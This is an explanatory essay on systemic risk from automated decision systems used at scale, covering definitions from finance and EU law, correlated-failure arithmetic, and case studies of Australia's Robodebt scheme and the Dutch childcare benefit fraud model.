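# Systemic risk from AI deployed at scale, and how control, ethics and accountability frameworks cope with it

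## What makes a risk systemic, and what the existing frameworks check

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system, rather than just one of its parts, breaks down or suffers serious harm. Economists developed the idea for banking, where trouble at one institution can spread to most of the others. European Union law has since applied the term to large online platforms, in the Digital Services Act of 2022, and to artificial intelligence (AI), in the AI Act of 2024.

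Systemic risk from AI is a concern partly because thousands of organisations may rely on the same model, decision rule or supplier. An organisation that puts a system to use, such as a welfare agency, employer or bank, is its deployer, as distinct from the developer or vendor that built it. When deployers rely on the same thing, their mistakes are no longer independent, and a flaw in it can reach all of their claimants, applicants and customers at once. This is a correlated failure, in which many units fail together because they share a cause.

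Governments and companies already check automated systems in many ways, from tests before release to lawsuits after harm. Most of these checks were designed for single systems and single mistakes. How well they handle correlated failure depends partly on what "systemic" means, which is less settled than its use in statutes suggests.

### The definitions from finance

Kaufman and Scott (2003) give one of the most cited definitions in *What Is Systemic Risk*. They define systemic risk as the chance of "breakdowns in an entire system", as distinct from the failure of single components. They say the sign of it is that most or all of the parts move together, which in banking means that failures cluster in one country or across several.

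Kaufman and Scott found three meanings of "systemic risk" in use. The first is a macroshock that hits most of an economy at nearly the same time, and people who use this definition usually don't specify how the damage spreads. The second is a chain reaction, in which Bank A defaults on Bank B, B's loss exceeds its capital, B defaults on Bank C, and so on. Only the first bank needs to be exposed to the original shock. The third is a common shock, which needs no direct link between banks. When one bank fails, depositors and lenders look for others with similar exposures and withdraw their money before anyone knows which of those banks are insolvent.

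In the 1990s, Kaufman described systemic risk as a chain reaction in which an event sets off "a series of successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets". This well-known wording is sometimes credited to Schwarcz (2008), but *Systemic Risk* quotes it as one of several conflicting definitions. In Schwarcz's own working definition, a shock triggers a chain of failures or significant losses, and as a result capital becomes more expensive or harder to get. Adding the effect on capital matters because it brings in those outside the financial system, such as a company that can no longer borrow. Schwarcz also separates systemic risk from "systematic" risk, the ordinary market swings that affect nearly every investor, so a bad year for all banks is not necessarily a systemic event.

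The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which created the European Systemic Risk Board after the financial crisis, also defines systemic risk partly by the harm it could do outside the financial system. The definition is "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. In 2019 the European Union reworded it to name the real economy of individual member states as well as that of the Union. The preamble of the 2010 text also lists three criteria for judging whether an institution or market is systemically important: its size, its substitutability (whether others could provide the same service if it failed) and its interconnectedness with the rest of the system. These are also sensible criteria for assessing an AI supplier.

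These definitions differ on whether systemic risk requires a chain of failures. Evidence from banking suggests they should not require one. When Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest bank in the United States, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent to it. The government protected all creditors, so none of these banks lost anything. Kaufman and Scott cite a congressional staff study which found that, without this protection, only 27 of them would have become insolvent even at a loss of sixty cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss. Kaufman and Scott also found that, more generally, problems at American banks did spread, but almost exclusively to banks with the same or similar exposures.

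That finding covers one country and predates the 2008 crisis, and the history is disputed. For the Great Depression, Schwarcz cites one study that attributes between a third and a half of bank failures to contagion and chains of illiquidity, and another that mostly blames the banks' own weaknesses. Systemic risk can also arise without one organisation's failure causing the next. Two employers that license the same hiring software may have no dealings with each other, but a flaw in that software will harm the applicants of both. This is closer to a common exposure than to a chain of failures, and the harm can spread without a panic.

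### Criteria for AI

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) draws four criteria from definitions of systemic risk in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems.

The first feature of a systemic risk is scale, meaning that the harm reaches a large part of a system, not just isolated incidents. The second is collective harm, which exceeds the sum of what individuals suffer, as when a social or institutional function stops working. The third is irreversibility, which Hacker and colleagues treat as a possibility rather than a requirement. The last is complexity, especially interconnection, which lets effects cascade in ways nobody can fully predict.

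Hallucination (a language model's confident production of false statements) shows how the criteria work. ChatGPT once wrongly linked a Norwegian man to child murder. The harm to him was serious, but Hacker and colleagues do not count such a case as systemic as long as it remains exceptional. They would count false output as systemic if it became so common that people lost trust in their sources of information, including the evidence that courts rely on. Correcting each falsehood might not restore that trust.

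The criteria are weakest for cases between a single error, which they exclude, and a collapse of public trust, which they include. They set no cut-off points, so these cases depend a good deal on judgment. Hacker and colleagues test their framework on large-scale discrimination, hallucination and environmental damage, and find all three systemic. A bank supervisor can count insolvencies, but nobody has an equally clear count for damage to "institutional functions", so two careful assessors could disagree about whether the same chatbot poses a systemic risk.

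More useful for sorting actual cases is their division of systemic risk into four levels, according to where the failure arises:

1. A single model that many organisations have adopted. If a leading language model produces biased output, the same bias turns up in hiring, lending and content moderation.
2. Several models that fail in step. Financial institutions whose models learned from similar data may all sell at the same moment and deepen a market fall.
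3. A model inside a large platform. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, produced sexual images of people without their consent, and did so at scale.
4. A model inside an institution. A predictive policing system trained on biased records can send patrols back to the same neighbourhoods and so entrench the bias.

The levels overlap. A hiring model that hundreds of employers use belongs to the first level, where it creates an algorithmic monoculture, meaning that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. It arguably belongs to the fourth level as well, because it becomes part of how institutions decide. Still, the division makes clear that systemic risk need not come from an unusually capable model. Hacker and colleagues criticize the AI Act on these grounds, because its definition ties systemic risk to the most advanced models.

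*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) covers a much broader range of risks. General-purpose AI models can do many different tasks, and companies can build them into many products. Uuk and colleagues found 1,781 documents in three academic databases, removed duplicates, and had three researchers screen the remaining 1,452. From the 86 they kept, they identified 13 categories of systemic risk, including discrimination, economic disruption, loss of control over AI, concentration of power, warfare and harms to non-humans, and 50 sources that contribute to such risks.

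Several of the 50 sources describe forms of shared dependence: algorithmic monoculture, common platforms that become central points of failure, reliance on particular providers, and networks in which a fault in one place causes faults elsewhere. Others discuss why harm is difficult to deal with afterwards. For instance, it is hard to say who is responsible when many parties have contributed to a system.

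The review is limited as evidence because it was a rapid first pass, many of the documents had not been peer reviewed, and Uuk and colleagues did not judge how plausible any of the risks are. Its thirteen categories reflect what academics have written about, not how often anything has gone wrong. Uuk and colleagues also follow the AI Act in using "systemic" for large-scale threats to society, and they acknowledge that finance uses the word differently. An enormous harm need not involve an interconnected breakdown, since a single weapon could kill a great many people without any correlation among deployers, and a correlated failure can be small. Both senses apply when shared technology turns a modest error into a large one, as some simple arithmetic shows.

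### Same average, different worst case

Suppose that 1,000 deployers each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. Let N be the number of deployers, p the probability that each one fails, and r the correlation between the failures of any two. The expected number of failures is Np, which is 10. It does not depend on r, so it is the same however much the deployers have in common.

The spread around the average is another matter. Each deployer on its own contributes a variance of p(1−p). Each ordered pair of deployers adds a covariance of r·p(1−p), and there are N(N−1) such pairs. Adding these up gives

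Variance = Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)r]

With 1,000 deployers, (N−1)r is large even when r is small. At r = 0 the variance is 9.9 and the standard deviation (its square root, which measures how far a typical year is from the average) is about 3. At r = 0.1 the bracket equals 100.9 and the standard deviation rises to about 32. At r = 1 the standard deviation is about 99.

| Correlation (r) | Average failures | Standard deviation | Chance of no failures | Chance of 100 or more | Chance of 500 or more |
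|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 | 1 in 23,000 | practically nil | practically nil |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 | 65% | 2.6% | about 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 | 99% | 1% | 1% |

A correlation alone does not determine the whole distribution, so the probabilities in the middle row also assume a standard model, the beta-binomial, in which all deployers share a failure rate that varies from year to year. Other models with the same correlation would give somewhat different probabilities, but the same average and standard deviation.

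With independent deployers, almost every year has around ten failures, which regulators and insurers can learn to expect. At full correlation, 99 years in 100 have no failures, and in the remaining year all 1,000 deployers fail together. A long record without failures is therefore weak evidence of safety when everyone depends on the same thing. Ten years without a failure would be extremely unlikely in the first row, but have a probability of about 90% in the last.

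Adding more deployers doesn't help either. If failures are independent, the share of deployers that fail gets closer to 1% as their number grows. But at r = 0.1, the standard deviation of that share stays at about 3.2 percentage points, whether there are a thousand deployers or a million. Schwarcz makes the same point about investors, who can't escape a risk that moves with the whole market by spreading their money over many assets.

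If the average number of failures is the same, it would matter little whether they happened together, provided that harm rose strictly in proportion to their number and someone could reliably pay for it over a century. Neither condition seems safe to assume. Neighbouring hospitals can take patients when ten hospitals lose their scheduling software, but not when every hospital loses it. Courts and complaint offices that can handle ten disputes a year cannot handle a thousand at once. The harm per failure therefore rises when failures happen together, which is what the criterion of collective harm is about.

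A large supplier, however, can afford better engineers and more testing than a thousand small deployers working separately, so sharing may lower p even as it raises r. Suppose a shared system fails with probability 0.1% a year instead of 1%. Even at full correlation, the average falls from ten failures a year to one. But the standard deviation is still about 32, ten times that of the independent deployers, and about once in a thousand years all the deployers fail together. Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how bad the joint failure would be and how well deployers could manage without the system. In banking, according to Kaufman and Scott, a chain of failures stops at the first bank with enough capital to absorb the loss. A deployer's equivalent of capital would be a second supplier, or staff who still know how to do the work by hand.

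### What the existing frameworks check

The checks on automated systems fall roughly into three kinds, according to what they are for.

A control framework consists of the tests, limits, monitoring, human review and stop mechanisms meant to keep a system within bounds. One common tool is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Article 55 of the AI Act requires it of companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk, as Hacker and colleagues explain in a September 2025 draft paper.

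An ethics framework is a set of principles and procedures, such as impact assessments and fairness tests, for making a system acceptable to the people it affects. For example, Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union to assess their effects on fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. The assessment must be "specific to their services".

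An accountability framework sets out who must explain a harm, whom the authorities can sanction and who pays. Its instruments include appeals, damages claims and the duty to report serious incidents, which Article 55 also imposes. Some instruments serve more than one purpose. For example, human oversight, which requires that a person review what an automated system does and be able to overrule it, is a control that also gives the public somebody to hold responsible.

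Most of these instruments examine a single model, organisation or case. A red team attacks one model, a fairness test typically compares how one system treats different groups, and an impact assessment covers one organisation's service. The official who reviews an automated decision has one file, and the court that hears an appeal usually has one claimant before it. Each check may be done well and still reveal nothing about what is happening in other places that use the same system.

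An auditor who studies a single deployer for long enough can estimate p, the chance that this deployer fails, but not r, because r is a correlation and measuring it requires observing at least two deployers together. In all three rows of the table, each deployer's audit would be based on the same 1% chance of failure. An auditor could notice that a deployer relies on a popular supplier, but would need to know who else relies on that supplier, and how heavily, before drawing any conclusion about the system.

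Individual deployers also have little reason to find out. Schwarcz compares systemic risk to a tragedy of the commons, in which each user of a shared pasture profits from grazing more animals, and all of them suffer when the grass is ruined. A bank that limits its own risk mostly protects others, so without regulation it will do too little. Similarly, the most widely used hiring software may well be the best choice for an individual employer, but the harm from every employer choosing it falls largely on applicants who will never work there.

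Separate checks of the same product can miss a risk. Hacker and colleagues warn that the company behind a model may test the model and the platform that hosts it may review the content, but neither may examine how the platform's recommendation system spreads a bad output to millions of people. They propose assessing the model and the platform together.

The clearest exception is in finance. The preamble to the European Union's 2010 regulation says that the arrangements of the time placed "too little emphasis on macro-prudential oversight" and scattered responsibility for it among various authorities. Macroprudential supervision covers the financial system as a whole, in addition to the supervision of each firm, and the European Systemic Risk Board was set up to carry it out. The Board can issue warnings and recommendations, and recipients of a recommendation must act on it or justify not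 doing so. The Digital Services Act moves partly in the same direction by requiring platforms to consider their effects on elections and public debate, which are collective by nature, but each platform still assesses only itself.

The cases test the claim that existing frameworks cope poorly with systemic risk from AI because most of them examine one system, one deployer or one victim at a time. The claim could be wrong in two ways. First, ordinary checks might catch correlated failures early, because if everyone uses the same model, a single good test or successful lawsuit can protect everyone. Second, the checks might fail for reasons unrelated to their narrow scope. Someone may have seen the whole pattern and had the power to stop the system but let it run, in which case a wider view would not have helped.

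## Robodebt: an unlawful calculation applied to hundreds of thousands of Australians

The Australian government ran Robodebt, a scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, from July 2015 to November 2019. It used no machine learning. Unlike the Dutch welfare systems that scored people for their risk of fraud, it relied on division that anybody could do on paper. It therefore shows the effects of automation at scale without the added problem of a model that nobody fully understands.

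A single agency, the Department of Human Services, ran the scheme and made a large number of individual decisions by the same rule, so they failed together. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Justice Murphy (2021) found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. The government had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

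### How averaging creates a debt

Australian law ties income support to what a person actually earns in each fortnight, so that people get help in the fortnights when they earn little or nothing. Tax records are less detailed, because an employer reports how much it paid an employee over a period that can be as long as the whole tax year. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023), which followed a public inquiry under a new government, Human Services estimated fortnightly earnings by dividing the employer's figure equally among the fortnights in the period, a method called income averaging.

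Suppose that a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year and nothing in the second. For 13 fortnights she makes A$2,000 and claims no benefit. For the next 13 she has no work, truthfully reports an income of zero and receives a benefit. Her employer has given the whole year as the period of employment. The scheme then worked like this:

1. Take the A$26,000 from the tax records.
2. Divide it by 26, which assigns her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year.
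3. Compare that with what she reported. In each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, she now appears to have concealed A$1,000.
4. Ask her to explain the difference online.
5. If she doesn't reply, or can't prove when she worked, recalculate her benefit from the assumed income and demand the difference.

Suppose also that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and stops once income reaches A$1,000 (the real rates were more complicated). She was correctly paid A$6,500. Averaging makes it appear that she was entitled to none of it, so the scheme demands the full A$6,500 back plus a 10% penalty, a total of A$7,150.

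Averaging leaves the yearly total correct but wrongly moves A$13,000 of her earnings from the months when she worked to the months when she didn't. This understates her income in the first half of the year by the same amount, but that doesn't help her because she claimed nothing then.

Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and few people with a steady wage all year need income support, so the method was least reliable for the people the department applied it to. Murphy thought it should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials that many recipients have casual or intermittent work. Averaging also suited students poorly. Peter Whiteford, a professor who studied averaging for the Royal Commission, pointed out in The Conversation that the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

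Some people who received demands had in fact been overpaid. When officials later recalculated debts from other evidence, they found that some people owed at least as much as they had already paid. The size of the error varied from person to person, but all the debts had the same legal defect. Murphy declared that a debt was invalid if it rested solely on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person had earned a constant fortnightly income.

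### What the automation took away

Human Services had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt, but it treated a discrepancy as only the start of an inquiry. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to show a large overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained unexplained, required the employer to supply details of individual payments.

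Robodebt dropped the check with the employer, and by September 2016 the department was sending 20,000 notices a week, as many cases as its reviewers had previously handled in a year. The original plan was for 866,857 reviews covering just three tax years.

Averaging was older than the scheme, although how common it had been is disputed. The Royal Commission found that staff had used it in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a later investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes a longstanding practice of averaging "as a last resort", after an officer had looked for better information and found none. Two of the officials who developed Robodebt told investigators that they saw no difference in principle between this practice and what the computer would do.

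They were right in a narrow sense, since a debt based on averaging alone was presumably just as weak when a person calculated it. But the officer's search had kept such debts rare. Without that search, averaging changed from a last resort to the usual method for anyone who didn't answer a letter.

Many people did fail to respond. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of recipients had made contact. Some letters went to addresses that were years out of date, and the department deliberately left out its compliance division's phone number to push people online. When people did log in and confirmed the annual income figure, which was often accurate, the system averaged it and raised a debt without warning them that it would. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

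To contest a debt, recipients had to prove what they had earned as much as five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep their payslips for six months. Some employers had since closed, and the debt notices did not explain the calculation, which made it hard to dispute.

This reversed the legal burden of proof. Terry Carney, a law professor and former member of the tribunal that reviews welfare decisions, noted in the lawyers' magazine LSJ that the Full Federal Court had settled this in 1984, ruling that the agency must prove a debt and cannot shift that burden to the alleged debtor.

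Robodebt used income averaging by design. The scheme also had plenty of ordinary software faults, including one that counted some earnings twice, but fixing them would have left averaging in place. The government expected the budget package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through that scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission observed that only automatic averaging by default could have produced the projected savings.

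### Why the checks did not stop it

In late 2014, before the scheme existed, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. In February 2015 two ministers received a briefing that said the law would have to change. But by 3 March the draft proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary, and it did not mention averaging.

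Deception is part of the explanation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told two Social Services officials on 27 February that the revised proposal would not involve averaging. He then deleted the reference to averaging. A Cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March.

By that date, according to the same investigation, the two officials knew that averaging was still part of the plan, and Human Services had persuaded them that it was legal. The Royal Commission had not found it credible that anyone closely involved could have thought new legislation was no longer needed. The two inquiries agree on most of the events but differ on what officials honestly believed, which matters a good deal in deciding who was to blame.

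Neither department sought independent legal advice before the proposal went to Cabinet. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that if they had, Cabinet would very likely not have approved the scheme without a change in the law. Outside advice came only in August 2018, when the law firm Clayton Utz wrote in a draft that averaging was not permissible. Nobody acted on the draft or had it finalised.

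The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, opened an inquiry in January 2017. By then newspapers had run many stories about people with demonstrably false debts, and there had been a report of a young man's suicide. The Ombudsman examined the whole scheme, including whether it was lawful.

Social Services gave him a new in-house opinion that supported averaging as a last resort and cited no statute or case. The department held back the 2014 advice. When he asked for earlier advice, officials provided it but falsely said that Human Services had since changed the scheme to meet the lawyers' concerns. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled him.

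The Ombudsman bore some responsibility too. In the Royal Commission's view, the explanation made no sense even on its own terms, yet he decided not to question the scheme's legal authority. His April 2017 report criticised many technical problems but concluded that the rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers and officials then cited it against journalists, academics and a Senate committee as proof that Robodebt was legal. This arguably left critics worse off than if there had been no inquiry.

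Recipients could also challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and a number of them won. Tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Human Services complied with each ruling but ignored the reasoning in other cases. It could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, but decisions there were public, unlike those of the first tier.

In *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018), published on the public-law blog AUSPUBLAW, Carney complained that the government had neither argued its legal case before the tribunal nor appealed against its many defeats. The Royal Commission, quoted in The Canberra Times, found that Social Services escaped the bad press that would have followed if people had known how many rulings against the government there were. Even Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at Human Services, admitted she had never read a key 2017 decision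 that the debts were unenforceable, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

The tribunal is the closest example of a check that failed because it looked at one victim at a time. Its members reached the right answer, but each ruling helped only the person who brought the case, and other recipients could not read it. Only the government could see the whole pattern, and it had a reason to disregard it.

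Scott Morrison, the social services minister in early 2015 and later prime minister, signed the briefing that mentioned the need for legislation. Weeks later he took a proposal to Cabinet that stated that no legislation was needed. The Royal Commission found that he should have asked why the advice had changed, and that by not asking he allowed Cabinet to be misled.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission rejected this. It noted that the proposal was one of 51 in Morrison's portfolio's budget submission, that the Cabinet committee was holding meetings of four to six hours at the time, and that ministers had to rely on what departments certified. If Morrison had asked a question, it would probably have been passed down to the officials who by then thought the scheme was lawful, and he would have received their answer. This is a plausible defence of Morrison, but it also suggests that ministerial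 oversight added little protection, because it depended on the same few officials as everything else.

It is much harder for the government to plead ignorance about the later years. The Royal Commission considered that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent by the beginning of 2017, and said the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then. Instead, Alan Tudge, the human services minister, used information about individual recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of power.

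### How the courts ended it

Two recipients, Masterton and Amato, challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. In March of that year, government lawyers advised Human Services that averaging could not establish Masterton's debt. Rather than defend the method in court, the department recalculated her debt to zero, hoping this would end the case. A defendant that gives each claimant what they want before a judge rules on whether a method is lawful can prevent a ruling that would protect other people.

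The pattern ended when the same lawyers suggested that the department consult the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General confirmed that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence of a steady income. The government then settled Amato's case on terms that included a court declaration to that effect. On 19 November 2019 it announced that it would stop raising debts on tax data alone. Recipients filed a class action the same day.

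In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the class action's main claim, which was for unjust enrichment. The government announced refunds soon afterwards. It returned some A$746 million, nearly everything it had collected, and cancelled what people still owed. These remedies came within months of a ruling on the method, after years of rulings on individual debts had failed to produce them. The ruling on the method came almost three years after the press had exposed the scheme.

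### The two settlements

The class action ended in a settlement of A$112 million, which Murphy approved in June 2021. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes the money as interest on the sums the government had taken, with legal costs included. Almost a third of the group received nothing (Williams, McEwan and Carter, 2021, *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient*). Murphy called the affair "a massive failure of public administration", but he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful. He cited the saying that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

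The Royal Commission brought new evidence to light by making thousands of internal documents public. In September 2024, two members of the group applied to appeal against the settlement so that they could add a claim of misfeasance in public office. This claim requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully, or were recklessly indifferent to it, and that they knew of or disregarded the likely harm. The government agreed to a new settlement in 2025, and Justice Beach (2026) approved it on 23 June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

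The settlement provides A$475 million in compensation, on top of the earlier A$112 million, and up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. People who lost money to an averaged debt can take a fixed A$1,750. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least what they had paid, can receive A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone in these groups can ask for an individual assessment instead, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. Close relatives and partners of someone who died can also claim if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death and the death made them ill.

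Only people who registered can receive compensation, and about 116,000 had done so, roughly a quarter of the number the scheme had billed. The earlier settlement did not require registration, and one objector told the court that vulnerable people were unlikely to realise they had to register. Robodebt also penalised people for not answering a letter, though those who don't register lose compensation rather than incur a new debt. Services Australia, which replaced Human Services, expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start individual ones in mid-2028, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026.

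### Who answered for it

The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations, several of them about the checks that had failed. For instance, it wanted the tribunal to publish significant first-tier decisions, and department heads to have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. It also asked the government to consider a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them, and said agencies should open their algorithms to independent experts. The Australian Government, which counts 56 recommendations, accepted all of them at least in principle.

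In a sealed chapter, the Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. Its inspector found that decision flawed because the anti-corruption commission's head had a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A deputy commissioner then led a new investigation and published the results on 11 March 2026. She found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and that the other four, including Morrison and the former head of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell, had not.

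She referred nobody for prosecution. Withnell and Wilson had made their most important admissions in the investigation's hearings, and the law bars prosecutors from using that testimony against them. She did not think the remaining evidence was enough for a conviction.

On one reading, the system worked, though slowly. The National Anti-Corruption Commission had to decide who had been corrupt, and it stressed that serious maladministration usually isn't corruption. It named the two people it found to have deceived others and published its reasons. The ban on using their testimony also helps such bodies get at the truth, since witnesses have to answer even when the answer incriminates them. The government has repaid the money and, according to the commission, has implemented the recommendations on Cabinet proposals and the Ombudsman. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal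 Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed the report as clearing him of misleading Cabinet.

Others see very little accountability for a scheme of this size. Andrew Wilkie (2026), a member of parliament who had warned about the scheme a decade earlier, called the findings "a rare moment of accountability" but thought many people would struggle to reconcile the lack of criminal referrals with the harm. A victim told the news agency AAP that the result was "grossly disappointing". Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* argues that ministers can escape responsibility by saying that nobody advised them, and that the two officials may face no consequences beyond damage to their reputations. The compensation comes from public funds, not from anyone who ran the scheme. Kate Chaney (2026), another member of parliament, was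 still calling for a law on automated government decisions.

The case for leniency is strongest for early 2015, when officials had muddled or concealed the legal position and ministers were working through dozens of proposals. It is weak for 2017 to 2019. The anti-corruption investigators examined only specific events, so they never had to decide who was responsible for letting the scheme continue after the tribunal and the press had exposed its faults. Beach called that continuation "clearly disreputable" and considered the case for misfeasance stronger for those years. But he was approving a settlement that both sides wanted, and he relied largely on the Royal Commission's account. No court has tried the misfeasance claim, and the settlement makes a trial unlikely.

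## Dutch welfare fraud models: the childcare benefits scandal and Amsterdam's attempt at a fair system

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Robodebt applied one fixed calculation to everybody, but the Dutch authority used a model trained on earlier cases to select some of the families it investigated. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021.

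By then the city of Amsterdam was developing its own model to select welfare applications for closer review. The tax authority had started using its model without first assessing the risks to human rights, but Amsterdam tried nearly every safeguard that advocates of ethical AI recommend. It also later let journalists examine the results, which makes the project an unusually good test of what an ethics framework can do.

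### How the tax authority's model chose whom to check

Childcare benefit refunds part of what parents pay for registered care, from a third of the cost for high earners to as much as 96% for low-income households. The tax authority pays it in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, so parents may have to return money even if they haven't cheated. About 583,000 households received the benefit, far too many to check by hand. From 2013 to 2019 the authority used a "risk classification model" to choose which ones to check.

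Much of what is known about the model comes from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the July 2020 report of the Dutch data protection regulator. The process went roughly like this:

1. Staff gave the model examples of correct and incorrect applications, and several dozen indicators to compare them by, such as the distance between a family's home and its childcare.
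2. The model worked out which indicators, in combination, best separated the incorrect applications from the correct ones, and turned the result into a scorecard.
3. Each month, before payments went out, it used the scorecard to give applications a risk score between 0 and 1.
4. The applications with the highest scores, in principle all those above 0.8, went to staff for manual review.
5. The authority held back payment while a reviewer checked the file and, in many cases, asked the parent for evidence.
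6. Staff regularly added new examples of correct and incorrect applications, and the model adjusted its weights.

The examples used to train the model limited how fair it could be. In a letter to parliament, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior minister responsible for benefits, explained that the authority had first trained it on cases from the forerunner of a fraud blacklist. Staff also kept a watch list of people and reviewed their every application or change by hand, often for years. The conclusions of those reviews became further training examples for the model.

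This could reinforce old suspicions. A reviewer could ask for a few documents or for complete records over a longer period, and someone asked for complete records is more likely to have something missing. If officials looked harder at one group, they would record more incorrect applications from it, even if its members made no more mistakes than anyone else. Similar applications would then get higher scores. The strength of this effect is unclear because the indicators and their weights changed constantly. A 2022 government review, *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, suggested random samples and control groups for future models. Using them earlier would have shown how often people outside the suspected groups made mistakes.

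One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The regulator could confirm its use from March 2016 to October 2018, though the tax authority said it had been in use since 2013. Foreign nationality alone could not produce a high score, but it raised the score of someone who also matched other indicators. The regulator found this discriminatory. Foreigners qualify for the benefit if they live in the country legally, so the authority could have used legal residence as an indicator instead. The authority dropped the nationality indicator in 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors, not because anyone had decided it was unlawful.

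The government's review found that 21% of the childcare benefit applicants whom the model sent for manual review did not have Dutch nationality, compared with 4% of all recipients. The selected applicants had an average income of €14,948, against €38,485 for all recipients, and 23% had a partner, against 86%. The review points out that people on low incomes receive the largest benefits and so risk the largest repayments, which may explain part of the pattern.

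Removing nationality as an indicator seems to have made little difference. In one month of 2019, after its removal, 21% of the 1,000 applicants with the highest scores were not Dutch, compared with 4.5% of the others. These figures are based on scores rather than completed reviews, but they suggest that other indicators had much the same effect. One of these measured how long ago a person's citizen service number had become active, which the authority's documentation said was meant to show how long they had been in the country. Half of those selected had had an active number for two years or less, compared with a median of 28 years for all recipients.

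### From a review to a full repayment demand

A member of staff, not the model, always decided whether a family would lose its benefit, so the system had human oversight of a kind. But reviewers could not see which indicators had produced a score. They knew only that the model had rated a file as risky, and had to find out for themselves what, if anything, was wrong with it.

Until October 2019, tax authority staff also applied the law very strictly. If a document was missing, or a parent had not paid a small part of her own share of the childcare costs, they could treat the entire claim as unjustified and demand all the money back.

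Suppose a parent on a low income has childcare costs of €12,500 a year. The benefit covers 96% of this, or €12,000, and she has to pay the remaining €500. If she pays only €450, the authority can reclaim the full €12,000. A high earner who also underpays by €50 can lose only about €4,200, because that is all she received. The rule was therefore harshest on the families with the least money.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the authority then treated parents. Reviewers could label a parent a fraudster however minor the error. If a parent with that label owed more than €3,000, the authority assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused to let them pay in instalments. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Some lost their homes, and others went bankrupt or divorced. The authority also had to recover enough money to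 cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to keep reclaiming benefits.

### How much of the harm the model caused

Many victims came to the authority's attention in other ways. A special team investigated childcare providers suspected of organising fraud, and staff then reviewed the parents who used those providers. According to the Staatssecretaris van Financiën, these investigations did not use the model. Staff also selected people through the watch list and a separate procedure for unusually large benefits.

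The government's later review, however, found that the model's risk scores had also gone to a screening team that helped start the group investigations, and that this team could pass the scores on to the investigators. The model may therefore have influenced those investigations too, although the review contains no estimate of how much.

Between 2014 and 2019 the model led to about 26,000 manual reviews of childcare benefit. That number can't be compared directly with the 35,000 wrongly accused parents, because some people went through several reviews, some reviews found nothing or found real errors, and many victims were never selected by the model. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by the investigative journalists at Lighthouse Reports, gives an algorithm "a leading role" in the scandal. Amnesty International, a severe critic of the model, calls it a "small but important" aspect, which fits the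 evidence better.

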